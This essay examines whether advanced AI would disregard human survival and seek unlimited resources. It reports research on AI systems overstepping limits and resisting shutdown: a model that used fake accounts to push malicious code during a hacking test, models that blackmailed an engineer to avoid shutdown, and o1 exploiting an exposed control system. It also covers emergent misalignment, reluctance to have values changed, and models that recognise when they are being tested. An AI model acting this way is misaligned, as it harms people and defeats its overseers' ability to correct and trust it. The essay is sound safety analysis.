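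Dung asks whether learning to solve a wide range of difficult problems requires particular goals. The answer could provide evidence about frequency. Developers can train an AI to earn almost any reward very well, including meaningless ones. Some game-playing AIs have learned to go round in circles forever because it earned them points. This suggests that skill and goals are independent in narrow tasks. It is still unknown whether almost any reward could also produce a general intelligence.

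### Evolution and other species

The minds people know best are a poor sample of minds in general. Yudkowsky's essay describes ATP synthase, a molecular machine that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria because they inherited it from common ancestors. Animal minds are also related, so a thousand species provide far fewer than a thousand independent examples of what minds can be like.

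Natural selection shaped all the minds we know of. Heylighen gives the example of an animal that spits out a bitter berry. Its sense of taste takes the place of selection, which would otherwise act by letting the animal die of poison. Care for offspring and loyalty to a group could arise in a similar way. Bostrom wouldn't be surprised if intelligent aliens had such motives, because they would also have evolved, but he argues that an AI needn't have any of these motives.

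Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to argue that training produces unintended goals. Natural selection favoured people who had many surviving children, yet in 2022 women in South Korea, a rich country with plenty of food, were having an average of only 0.78 children each. *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* criticises the comparison as an extended metaphor, not a testable theory. AI training also differs from evolution in that developers can choose what an AI learns from and correct particular mistakes, whereas evolution could only favour genes that left more copies. The comparison shows that selection can produce minds that want something other than what they were selected for, but it can't show how often AI training will do so.

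The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't settle whether a frog is trying to catch flies or small black dots, because in a pond a frog with either aim catches the same flies. Belrose and Pope draw a hopeful lesson from this. They think the frog's aim doesn't matter, because evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and AI training has the same, fairly easy task. But the aim would matter if someone filled the pond with black pellets, because a frog trying to catch black dots would eat them. An AI that had just taken over the world would also be in a situation very unlike its training, and that is when people would most need to know its goals.

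Human treatment of other species is the closest example of one kind of mind having power over others. Hunters wiped out Steller's sea cow within 27 years of its discovery by Europeans in 1741. They wanted food and had nothing against the animals, but nobody with power over the species cared enough to stop the killing. Conservationists did care about the southern white rhino and, though a minority, helped it recover from fewer than 100 animals around 1900 to well over 10,000, even though the land could have been used for other things. Neither case shows whether an AI would care, and many other species have survived only because people had no use for them or couldn't reach them.

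### What it would take to know

A theory of minds in general would have to connect how a mind comes about with what it wants. Given a process, such as evolution on a certain kind of planet or training on a certain collection of text, a good theory would predict what share of the resulting minds would care at all about human survival. Yampolskiy proposes a new field, "intellectology", to study minds of every kind. To test a theory in this field, researchers would have to make predictions about minds they hadn't yet examined.

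For a particular kind of AI training, they could begin by measuring the share directly. Suppose they trained 300 AIs independently by the same method and found that none was indifferent. If the method produced indifference 1% of the time, the chance of that result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%

so they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. They would first need a way to find out what an AI wants that a schemer couldn't fool, and the result would cover only that method and AIs of roughly that ability.

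Nobody could complete a study of what minds in general are like before AGI exists, because none of the minds in the sample would be an AGI. But people only need to know what a few companies' training methods tend to produce, not what most possible minds are like, and researchers can study that in today's systems. The hardest thing to predict would be whether an AI's goals stay the same once it is powerful enough to stop people from correcting them.

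## What existing AI systems show about regard for humans

Developers train language models instead of writing goals into their code, so nobody can find out what a model values by reading its program. Researchers can make a model choose between outcomes, watch how it treats people while it works, or train it further and see what changes. The results are evidence about whether an AI would be indifferent to humans and whether it would try to take control, but not about what an indifferent AI would do once in control.

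### Stated preferences about human lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first. They then looked for values that would explain the answers. Each outcome *x* has an average value *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), and the chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

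Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)))

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If *x* is worth 1 more than *y* on average and both variances are 0.5, the model picks *x* about 84% of the time.

The answers of larger models fitted a set of values well, which random or contradictory answers would not. In the largest, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle, with *x* preferred to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, was below 1%.

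The values were often ugly. In its answers, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, weighted one Japanese life roughly the same as ten American lives, and put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. But the answers still gave both American and Japanese lives some value, so they count against strict indifference and put *w*, the weight an AI gives to human survival on the scale used earlier, above zero.

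They are weaker evidence of how large *w* would be for humanity as a whole. To calculate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve in which *N* lives are worth *a* ln *N* + *b*. On that curve, going from one life to ten adds as much value as going from 800 million to eight billion. The curve summarises answers to short hypothetical questions and isn't a forecast. Still, an AI whose concern for people levelled off like this might easily sacrifice them for a goal whose value kept growing.

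Two other results are relevant to the risk of AI takeover. Larger models tended to be more strongly opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, which is reassuring. They were also less willing to have their values changed, which would help people if those values were good but would make any mistakes in them harder to correct.

A model's answers also depend on the task it is doing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, valued 50 outcomes. The models answered each question on its own, and then as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Their overall rankings hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed a lot. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest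 rate was 2.47 times the lowest, and the sum of money that a model treated as equal to one life could nearly double. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death for six of seven world regions, but it did so for none of them when it had no task or was writing a news article or Reddit post.

The models' answers were most stable on world events such as nuclear war, the outcomes closest to extinction. So their stated opposition to catastrophe seems more stable than the value they place on a single life. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether a new context changes what a model prefers or only its guess about what the user expects.

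### Whether stated preferences affect behaviour

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they claim to prefer. The researchers asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. Most of the outcomes were lives saved, for instance among people of a given nationality or religion.

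AI judges that weren't told what the sponsor had promised compared work a model did when promised an outcome it ranked highly with work it did when promised one it ranked low. The work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. Promising a preferred outcome produced no better work than promising nothing. Work done after an instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models weren't already doing their best.

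This is good evidence that a consistent ranking needn't work as a motive. But consequences did matter when success would fund something harmful. The models' work then won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the effect may reflect training against particular topics more than concern for the victims.

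A real incident gives better evidence of what a model will do when harming people helps it finish a task. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

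Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, without good reason, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

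Soares's argument also has people coming to harm because they are in the way of something else. But the incident doesn't show that *w* was zero, because the model may have given people some weight and still given more to the data it was looking for. Its bad excuses may be weak evidence of some regard, since a system that gave people no weight would have no need to conclude that they weren't real. The excuses could equally be a habit that training had rewarded. The incident is bad news about the risk of takeover, because it shows a capable model setting aside the limits of its task.

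### Hostility from narrow training

Developers can also damage a model's regard for people by accident. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect the team first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code and no warning. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were harmful, and in some it said that AIs should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

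Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code didn't cause it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. They therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intentions in the examples matter more than the code. The effect also appeared in a model with no safety training, so safety training can't be the only cause.

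These models expressed hostility, with *w* below zero. Redwood Research had considered hostility a possible but unlikely by-product of training, and emergent misalignment makes it look more plausible. But giving a nasty answer is very different from pursuing human extinction. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, and warn that their questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

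Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that a model learns about villains from the text it is first trained on, and later training on bad examples makes it act like one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning four models on bad examples strengthened patterns of internal activity linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Directly strengthening single patterns made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting the patterns in misaligned models nearly eliminated such answers. Among a million web documents, those that best matched the patterns were often about villains and domination.

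*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a stricter test on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers located a set of such patterns before any fine-tuning, then blocked them while the model learned from bad examples. Blocking them reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the patterns to a model that had not been trained on the bad examples raised its rate to as much as 45.4%.

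Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the villain explanation. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how closely each of 822 test questions resembled the bad examples. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models that were only told to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Rewriting the examples in a different format, such as presenting medical advice as computer code, roughly halved the effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found they could predict the damage from a model's internal activity before fine-tuning.

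Both explanations may be partly right. The model could learn the behaviour from stories about villains, and a situation's similarity to the bad examples could determine whether the behaviour appears. Under both explanations, the behaviour depends on what the model has read, whereas the counting arguments treat an AI as a random draw from possible minds.

The effect may also be less lasting than it looks. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover almost at once after a few good examples, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly switch a model between good and bad behaviour. This suggests that both the hostility and the good behaviour in these experiments are shallow.

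Developers also cannot always spot the data that makes a model misaligned. In one experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code wrote sequences of numbers. Training another model on those numbers could make it misaligned too, even after the researchers had removed 34 numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

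### Training that carries over

Anthropic has had some success in getting good behaviour to carry over to new situations. In 2025 it found that, in a fictional scenario, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried to fix this in Claude Sonnet 4 (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). They tested the model on invented dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

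| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI behaving well | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI also reasoning about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same dilemmas and reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

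What the AI learned from the advice carried over to a quite different situation, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. In training it only helped a user think through a problem, whereas in the tests it had to act itself. The quality of the explanations seems to have mattered most. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, misbehaviour went back up to 19%.

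Training a model on text about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, but this was an easy test because that training was also meant to make the model harmless. A harder test would be long training on mathematics or business tasks, where harming people might sometimes earn a reward. In a separate project that used AI agents to find ways of correcting other models' alignment failures, Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive training on other tasks.

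Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

Some of the results in *Teaching Claude Why* support the same conclusion. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on dilemmas like those in the tests, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. So some alignment training carries over well to new situations and some hardly at all, and Kutasov and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand why their best methods work. Until somebody does, a model's good behavior in one set of situations is weak evidence of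 how it will behave in very different ones.

These experiments show that developers can change how a model treats people without writing a rule for every case. This is evidence against the idea that training has no influence on an AI's goals, but weaker evidence that the model values people for their own sake. An AI could avoid blackmail because it had learned that Claude doesn't blackmail, and we would not then know what it would do if it stopped acting as Claude.

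### When a model suspects a test

Good behaviour in a test is less convincing if the model has worked out that it is being tested. UK AISI reported in December 2026 that a pre-release Claude model had considered this possibility in almost every case in an alignment test. The finding accompanies AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

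A model that suspects it is being tested may behave no differently. Anthropic has looked for signs inside Claude Mythos 5.2 that such suspicion affects its behaviour. A second AI judged that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour.

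The size of the problem shows up in the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI that cares about people behaves well in 99% of tests, and an indifferent one that can't recognise tests does so in 20%. Passing a test is then about five times as likely for the caring AI. Anyone who began at 50% should now be 83% sure that the AI cares. Now suppose that the indifferent AI recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. It passes

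0.9 + (0.1 × 0.2) = 92%

of the time, so the ratio falls to 1.08, and the same person should be only 52% sure.

We can learn something from a failed test even when we would learn almost nothing from a passed one. In the same example, the indifferent AI fails 80 times as often as the caring one if it can't recognise tests, and eight times as often if it can.

A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5 repeatedly attacked people after reasoning that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of failure, even though the model might never attack anyone it believed to be real. Their advice seems right, because the model had bad reasons for thinking the people were simulated and could find equally bad reasons outside a test.

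Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic and AISI tested them. According to XenoSpectrum, the two organizations disagree about whether the reason is better training or the models' awareness of being tested. If it is training, developers have made progress on how AIs treat people, but otherwise the newer models may only be better at spotting tests.

### From today's systems to stronger ones

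The models in these studies give people some weight, at least in what they write, so they are not strictly indifferent, as Soares's argument requires. A stronger AI might not share that regard, and Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment across all situations is very unlikely in the models it covers. One limitation it lists is that a model's behavioural tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

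The trends so far don't settle whether more capable models have more regard for humans. Larger models give more consistent answers about what they value and tend to oppose coercive power more strongly, but they also become more hostile after exposure to bad examples. Greater capability may therefore make a model's values more definite without making them kinder.

Even if nearly all strong AIs cared about people, the ones that took over might not. Suppose developers build 1,000 strong AIs, of which 990 care about people and ten are indifferent. If 0.1% of the caring ones and 20% of the indifferent ones take control, we should expect about three takeovers, two of them by indifferent AIs, even though only 1% of the AIs are indifferent.

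The evidence also can't settle the dispute between Soares and Christiano, because none of these studies could detect a motivation as weak as the one Christiano thinks would be enough to save people. Zhou and Ackerman, for example, could have missed an effect of two or three percentage points. A model that harms someone to finish a task might still protect people if it had to give up almost nothing to do so, and researchers have mostly tested models in situations where the models had something substantial to gain.

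Finally, no experiment can give a model real power over everyone. Researchers can tell a model that it has this power and watch what it does, but its behavior is little evidence of how it would use real power unless it believes them, and the AIs most capable of a takeover would probably also be the hardest to fool.

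## Whether most goals lead an AI to seek unlimited resources

An AI that gives no weight to human survival could still be harmless if its goals require few resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to fetch someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources or to turn that person's atoms into something else, since either would delay the delivery. Soares's argument applies only to an AI that can always pursue its goals a little better with more energy, matter or security.

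### From useful to pursued

In 2008 Omohundro argued that most highly capable AI systems would have reason to keep themselves running, protect their current goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives". In 2012 Bostrom turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. In defining it, he inferred that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because those things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

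The philosopher David Thorstad objects to this inference in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. Gallow makes a similar point about becoming a billionaire, which would be useful to him but not worth the time it would take. Predicting a catastrophe also requires saying how much power agents would pursue. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, which is a way of seeking some power, but very few people try to rule the world. He calls the stronger claim "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", which is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue some things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

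### An AI with no interest in a region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, tried to put the thesis on a mathematical footing. Their model divides the universe into *n* regions. The AI acts in each one, and it can spend resources from one region in another. Its utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state *s* of each region:

*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

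The AI is indifferent to a region if that region's term in its utility function stays the same whatever happens there. Under the main theorem, every optimal plan takes resources from such a region, even if people live there, when two conditions hold. Extraction must yield more resources than it uses, as when solar panels return more energy than it took to make them. The extra resources must also let the AI achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them.

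A further theorem covers an AI that cares slightly about the people's region. If the state of that region can change the AI's utility by at most Δ, the AI still takes resources when the gain in utility elsewhere is greater than Δ. This restates the earlier comparison between *w* and *c*.

Both theorems guarantee only that the AI takes something. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy world to show that it might take nearly everything. Each region of this world is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X. The AI can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy, and it can use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in every region except the people's, where it doesn't care how the cells are marked.

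Suppose the people's region reads 0110 and the only other region reads 0000. If the AI leaves the people's cells alone, it can burn two of the other cells and use the energy to change the remaining two to 1s. If it burns all four of the people's cells, it can change all four of the others to 1s. An AI that cared about the people's region would leave their cells alone only if the state of those cells could change its utility by at least two points. Even then, it might rearrange them to suit itself, in a way the people might not like.

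In this model, the AI leaves a region alone if extracting resources there would use more resources than it yields, if the AI has no use for anything in the region, or if it cares enough about keeping the region as it is.

The proof is of little help when the AI has no use for more resources. If every cell outside the people's region already held a 1, for example, burning theirs would gain nothing. The theorem covers what an AI does when more resources would help it, but not how many goals meet that condition. The model also assumes that the AI finds the best possible plan, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept a real system with limited computing power might never do.

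### What "most" means

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines how many goals favour power. It represents goals as reward functions, which give each state of the world a number for the AI to maximise. Suppose an AI can go left or right. Going left leads to a single end state, where it stays forever. Going right lets it choose among three end states. The AI maximises only its long-run average reward, so it goes to whichever reachable end state has the highest reward.

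If the rewards of the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the chance that going right is better is 3/4.

Turner and colleagues define "most" without relying on a particular distribution of reward functions. For example, a reward function that gives the four end states rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be rearranged in 24 ways. The 4 goes to a state on the left in six of these and to a state on the right in 18. A choice is better for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour that choice as favour the alternative. This definition counts every rearrangement equally, though Turner and colleagues note that some may be more likely than others in practice.

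If the left-hand state represents the AI being switched off, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of lasting outcomes possible. If dying led to one outcome and staying alive to 1,000, and the rewards were independent, staying alive would be optimal for 99.9% of reward functions. The effect depends on how much the AI values later rewards. An AI that cared only about its next reward would be equally likely to go left or right.

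These results identify the optimal choices, which are those that would earn the most reward. A trained AI may not find those choices, and may not be trying to earn reward at all. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where some sequence of actions would lead you to buy the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. They state that their results don't prove that a superintelligence would seek power, and that developers usually try to choose good reward functions instead of random ones.

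The theorems also don't measure resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture, at the end of their paper, that optimal AIs would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Even the move that keeps more options open isn't always optimal for most reward functions. In one of their examples, one move keeps three end states in reach and the other keeps only two of those three, yet the second move is optimal for two thirds of reward functions because the first is usually a detour.

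Thorstad shows how easily the count can change. Suppose developers replaced shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the AI could never leave, where it would do harmless things such as counting sheep. If going left led to nine Dreamland end states instead of the one shutdown state, Dreamland would contain nine of the twelve end states, and three quarters of reward functions would favour it.

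One could reply that an AI would see nine ways of counting sheep as much the same. Thorstad sympathises with this reply but points out that it abandons the method of counting states. He is right that the count alone proves little. A better argument would count only outcomes that differ in ways the AI cares about, and control of a planet probably offers many more of those than Dreamland does. But counting them requires knowing something about the AI's goals, and the theorems were meant to apply without that knowledge.

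### Desires chosen at random

Gallow models random goals differently and gets a different result. He gives each possible world an independent random value, and his worlds include what the AI did as well as what it achieved. An AI that most wants to calculate the digits of pi might therefore dislike taking time off to seize the world's resources. When desires are random in this way, an AI is equally likely to prefer either of two acts, even if only one would bring it power.

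He does find three weaker tendencies. The AI leans towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency to acquire resources or stay alive.

The preference for later choices is closely related to the effect described in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose an AI with random desires is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. The first prize is its favourite only one time in ten, so it waits on the first day 90% of the time. But Gallow shows that this preference needn't make an AI cautious. An AI with random desires will probably play Russian roulette if surviving brings another choice and the safe option ends the game.

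Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that Gallow's paper is mostly about single decisions, whereas a takeover would involve a long series of them, and that his results for series of decisions don't contradict the instrumental convergence thesis. His random desires are also odd, because an AI's desire for a world with 100 paperclips is completely unrelated to its desire for one with 101, so it may love the first and hate the second. Familiar goals are more orderly, and many of them are easier to achieve with more resources. Gallow shows that rationality alone doesn't lead an AI to seek resources, but the goals that AIs actually get could still do so.

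The reference entry *Instrumental convergence* uses a third sense of "most", under which a strategy is convergent if it is best for most goals that have short descriptions. This excludes the chaotic goals that make up nearly all of Gallow's space. It doesn't settle whether most goals lead an AI to seek unlimited resources, because an open-ended goal like "make as many paperclips as possible" and a limited one like "fetch a quart of milk" both have short descriptions.

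### Some power and all of it

An AI that wants some power may not want all of it. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the instrumental convergence thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, he thinks the best account compares one course of action with another, and that extreme power doesn't generally promote a goal better than moderate power does. Seizing extreme power also has drawbacks, and a more specialised method may work better.

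Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that an AI far superior to people could disempower them with little effort. An AI could also seek power alongside a more direct method, just as people who need water to survive also look after their health. They distinguish open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, from closed-ended ones, such as having fun tonight, and argue that extreme power would help with many open-ended goals. Gallow objects to the assumption that a superintelligence could gain power at little cost. A cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low already assumes something about the agent's desires.

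Other objections give reasons for an AI that cares even slightly about others to hold back, but they don't apply to a strictly indifferent one. Thorstad says that valuing other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law keeps him from robbing a bank. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that AIs might want power without wanting it enough to seek extinction. They compare such AIs to states that stop short of obliterating every competitor because they place some value on the people who live there. Neither argument explains why an AI with no such care would stop at moderate power.

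In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney partly defends the thesis. He proves that if an option widens what an AI can bring about in every direction, any AI that prefers some outcomes to others will accept at least a small risk to get it. But most real options open some possibilities and close others, and he proves that no ranking by power can cover all options. He concludes that the thesis is more useful for predicting the behavior of AIs with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which are the AIs relevant to the question of extinction.

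### Goals that can be satisfied

The size of the risk an AI would accept depends on how much it still has to gain. Suppose an AI wants exactly 100 paperclips and is 99.9% sure of getting them. Taking over the world would make it certain, but the attempt has a chance *f* of failing, and failure would mean no paperclips. The AI gains by trying only if

1 − *f* > 0.999

so *f* must be below 0.1%. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible, and expected a million times as many after a takeover, would try even if it had a 99.9% chance of failing.

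A goal that can be satisfied therefore protects people mostly before a takeover. Once the AI is in control, *f* no longer matters, and an AI that maximises its chance of success may still add guards and build spare factories to gain the last 0.1% of certainty. Whether people die then depends on whether gaining that 0.1% takes resources they need to survive. A goal with an end, such as fetching the milk, is safer still, because the AI has nothing left to improve once it has delivered the milk.

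The same arithmetic suggests that AIs with modest goals would seldom attempt a takeover. Open-ended goals are therefore probably more common among AIs that seize control than among AIs in general, just as indifference is.

In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon suggested designing agents that "satisfice", meaning they accept any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. A satisficing AI wouldn't keep working for the last 0.1% of improvement. But it might accept a terrible plan that met its standard. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that one sure way to meet the standard is to build a powerful agent that does maximise.

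### Whether an easygoing AI would last

Yudkowsky makes that point as part of a broader reply in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He imagines OpenAI building an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. He argues that OpenAI would call it a failure and build another, and that if OpenAI stopped, Meta or a dozen start-ups would carry on.

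Yudkowsky next argues that training an AI on harder and harder problems makes it more persistent. In 2024, OpenAI tested its o1 model by asking it to break into a piece of software and retrieve some text, but a fault in the test had kept the software from starting. The model searched the network, found a control system that the testers had left exposed, and used it to start a new copy of the software that printed the text. OpenAI had rewarded o1 for reasoning that reached correct answers, which had taught it to notice mistakes and try other approaches. Yudkowsky argues that an AI without such habits couldn't cure cancer, and that a company will always make a little more money from an AI that tries harder.

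An AI can be persistent without having an open-ended goal, though. Yudkowsky also cites the chess program Stockfish, which will defend every pawn, but its goal ends at checkmate, and o1's task ended once it had the text. Customers pay for an AI that completes their work, and few would pay for one that kept collecting resources afterwards. Some would, however, pay for an AI that made a company as profitable as possible, which is an open-ended goal. Commercial pressure clearly favours persistence, and it favours open-ended goals to the extent that customers have open-ended tasks.

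Yudkowsky adds two arguments that don't depend on companies. The first is that laziness may not last, because the least effort for a lazy AI might be to build hard-working helpers or rewrite itself. This shows that a satisficing AI could produce a maximising one, but not that it would. It could also build a helper that stops when the job is done. The argument gets stronger over long periods if the change goes only one way. If a lazy AI had a 1% chance each year of creating a successor that never eased off, the chance of this happening within a century would be

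1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

The abstract of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the assumption that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. If the paper is right, the goals of hard-working successors might change too, so we couldn't count on either kind of AI to keep its original goals.

Yudkowsky's other argument is that a goal covering the whole world is simpler than one with added limits on its reach in space, time and effort. He argues that if training gives an AI a hundred different wants, at least one will probably be open-ended, and that one is enough to make the AI want all the Sun's energy. If each want independently had a 5% chance of being open-ended, the chance of at least one would be 99.4%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it would be only 9.5%. He offers no measurement to show which chance is closer to the truth, and wants that come from the same training are unlikely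 to be independent.

So Yudkowsky's reply relies mainly on commercial pressure. One can show by logic that an easygoing AI might not stay easygoing, but the claim that somebody will build a more driven one is a forecast about companies, and governments could make it false. Yudkowsky acknowledges this when he names an international treaty to shut down superintelligence development as an answer to the problem.

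### How to tell the difference

Researchers could look for a limit to an AI's wants by offering it more resources at a price. Let *r* be the resources it already has and *V*(*r*) their value to it. Offer to double them, at a risk *p* of losing everything. If losing everything is worth zero, the AI accepts whenever

*p* < 1 − *V*(*r*) / *V*(2*r*)

The table shows the highest risk that each of three hypothetical AIs would accept. One unit of resources is the amount that leaves the AI in the last column half satisfied.

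| Resources it already has | Value keeps pace with resources, *V* = *r* | Value grows ever more slowly, *V* = ln(1 + *r*) | Value approaches a limit, *V* = *r* / (1 + *r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 50% | 37% | 25% |
| 1,000 units | 50% | 9% | 0.05% |
| 1,000,000 units | 50% | 5% | 0.00005% |

An AI whose wants have a limit soon refuses to risk anything for more, while one without a limit keeps taking risks, though perhaps smaller ones. Small-scale tests can't detect a very distant limit. If one unit were a galaxy, even the AI in the last column would accept a nearly 50% risk to double everything on Earth. Human survival depends mainly on whether an AI's wants level off before it needs the resources people live on.

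Researchers could give one of today's AI systems a task with a clear end and, once it had finished, offer it more computing power, money or access. If it accepted these without having to give anything up, that might only be a habit, and if it gave up a little to get them, it might be guarding against mistakes. If it kept giving up a lot for them after the task could no longer benefit, that would be strong evidence of an open-ended goal.

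If the AI stopped, we would learn less, because it might have recognised the test, or the offers might have been too small to show what it would do with more. Yudkowsky makes the same point about people, who may seem to have no ambition to rule the universe only because nobody has ever offered it to them.

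## Whether armed forces would build it, and what that would change

Armed forces want systems that can beat opponents who fight back, and they have weapons to connect those systems to. People who expect AI to cause extinction often cite military development as evidence. Such development could raise the risk by making an AI hostile, arming it, shortening its testing, or hiding its faults from outsiders.

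### Training to defeat people

When a system plans real attacks, its success is measured partly by whether people die or lose the ability to resist. If training turned that measure into a final goal, the system would place a negative value on the survival of at least some people, which would make it hostile rather than indifferent.

A commander wants to defeat the enemy and keep their own population alive, and an AI that learned both aims would have a strong reason to protect millions of people. But training might turn hostility to an enemy into hostility to humanity. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, training GPT-4o on insecure code made it hostile to people in general. This didn't happen when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code, so training that presents force as lawful defence may be less harmful than its subject suggests. The experiment involved programming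 rather than weapons, so it is only weak evidence for either possibility.

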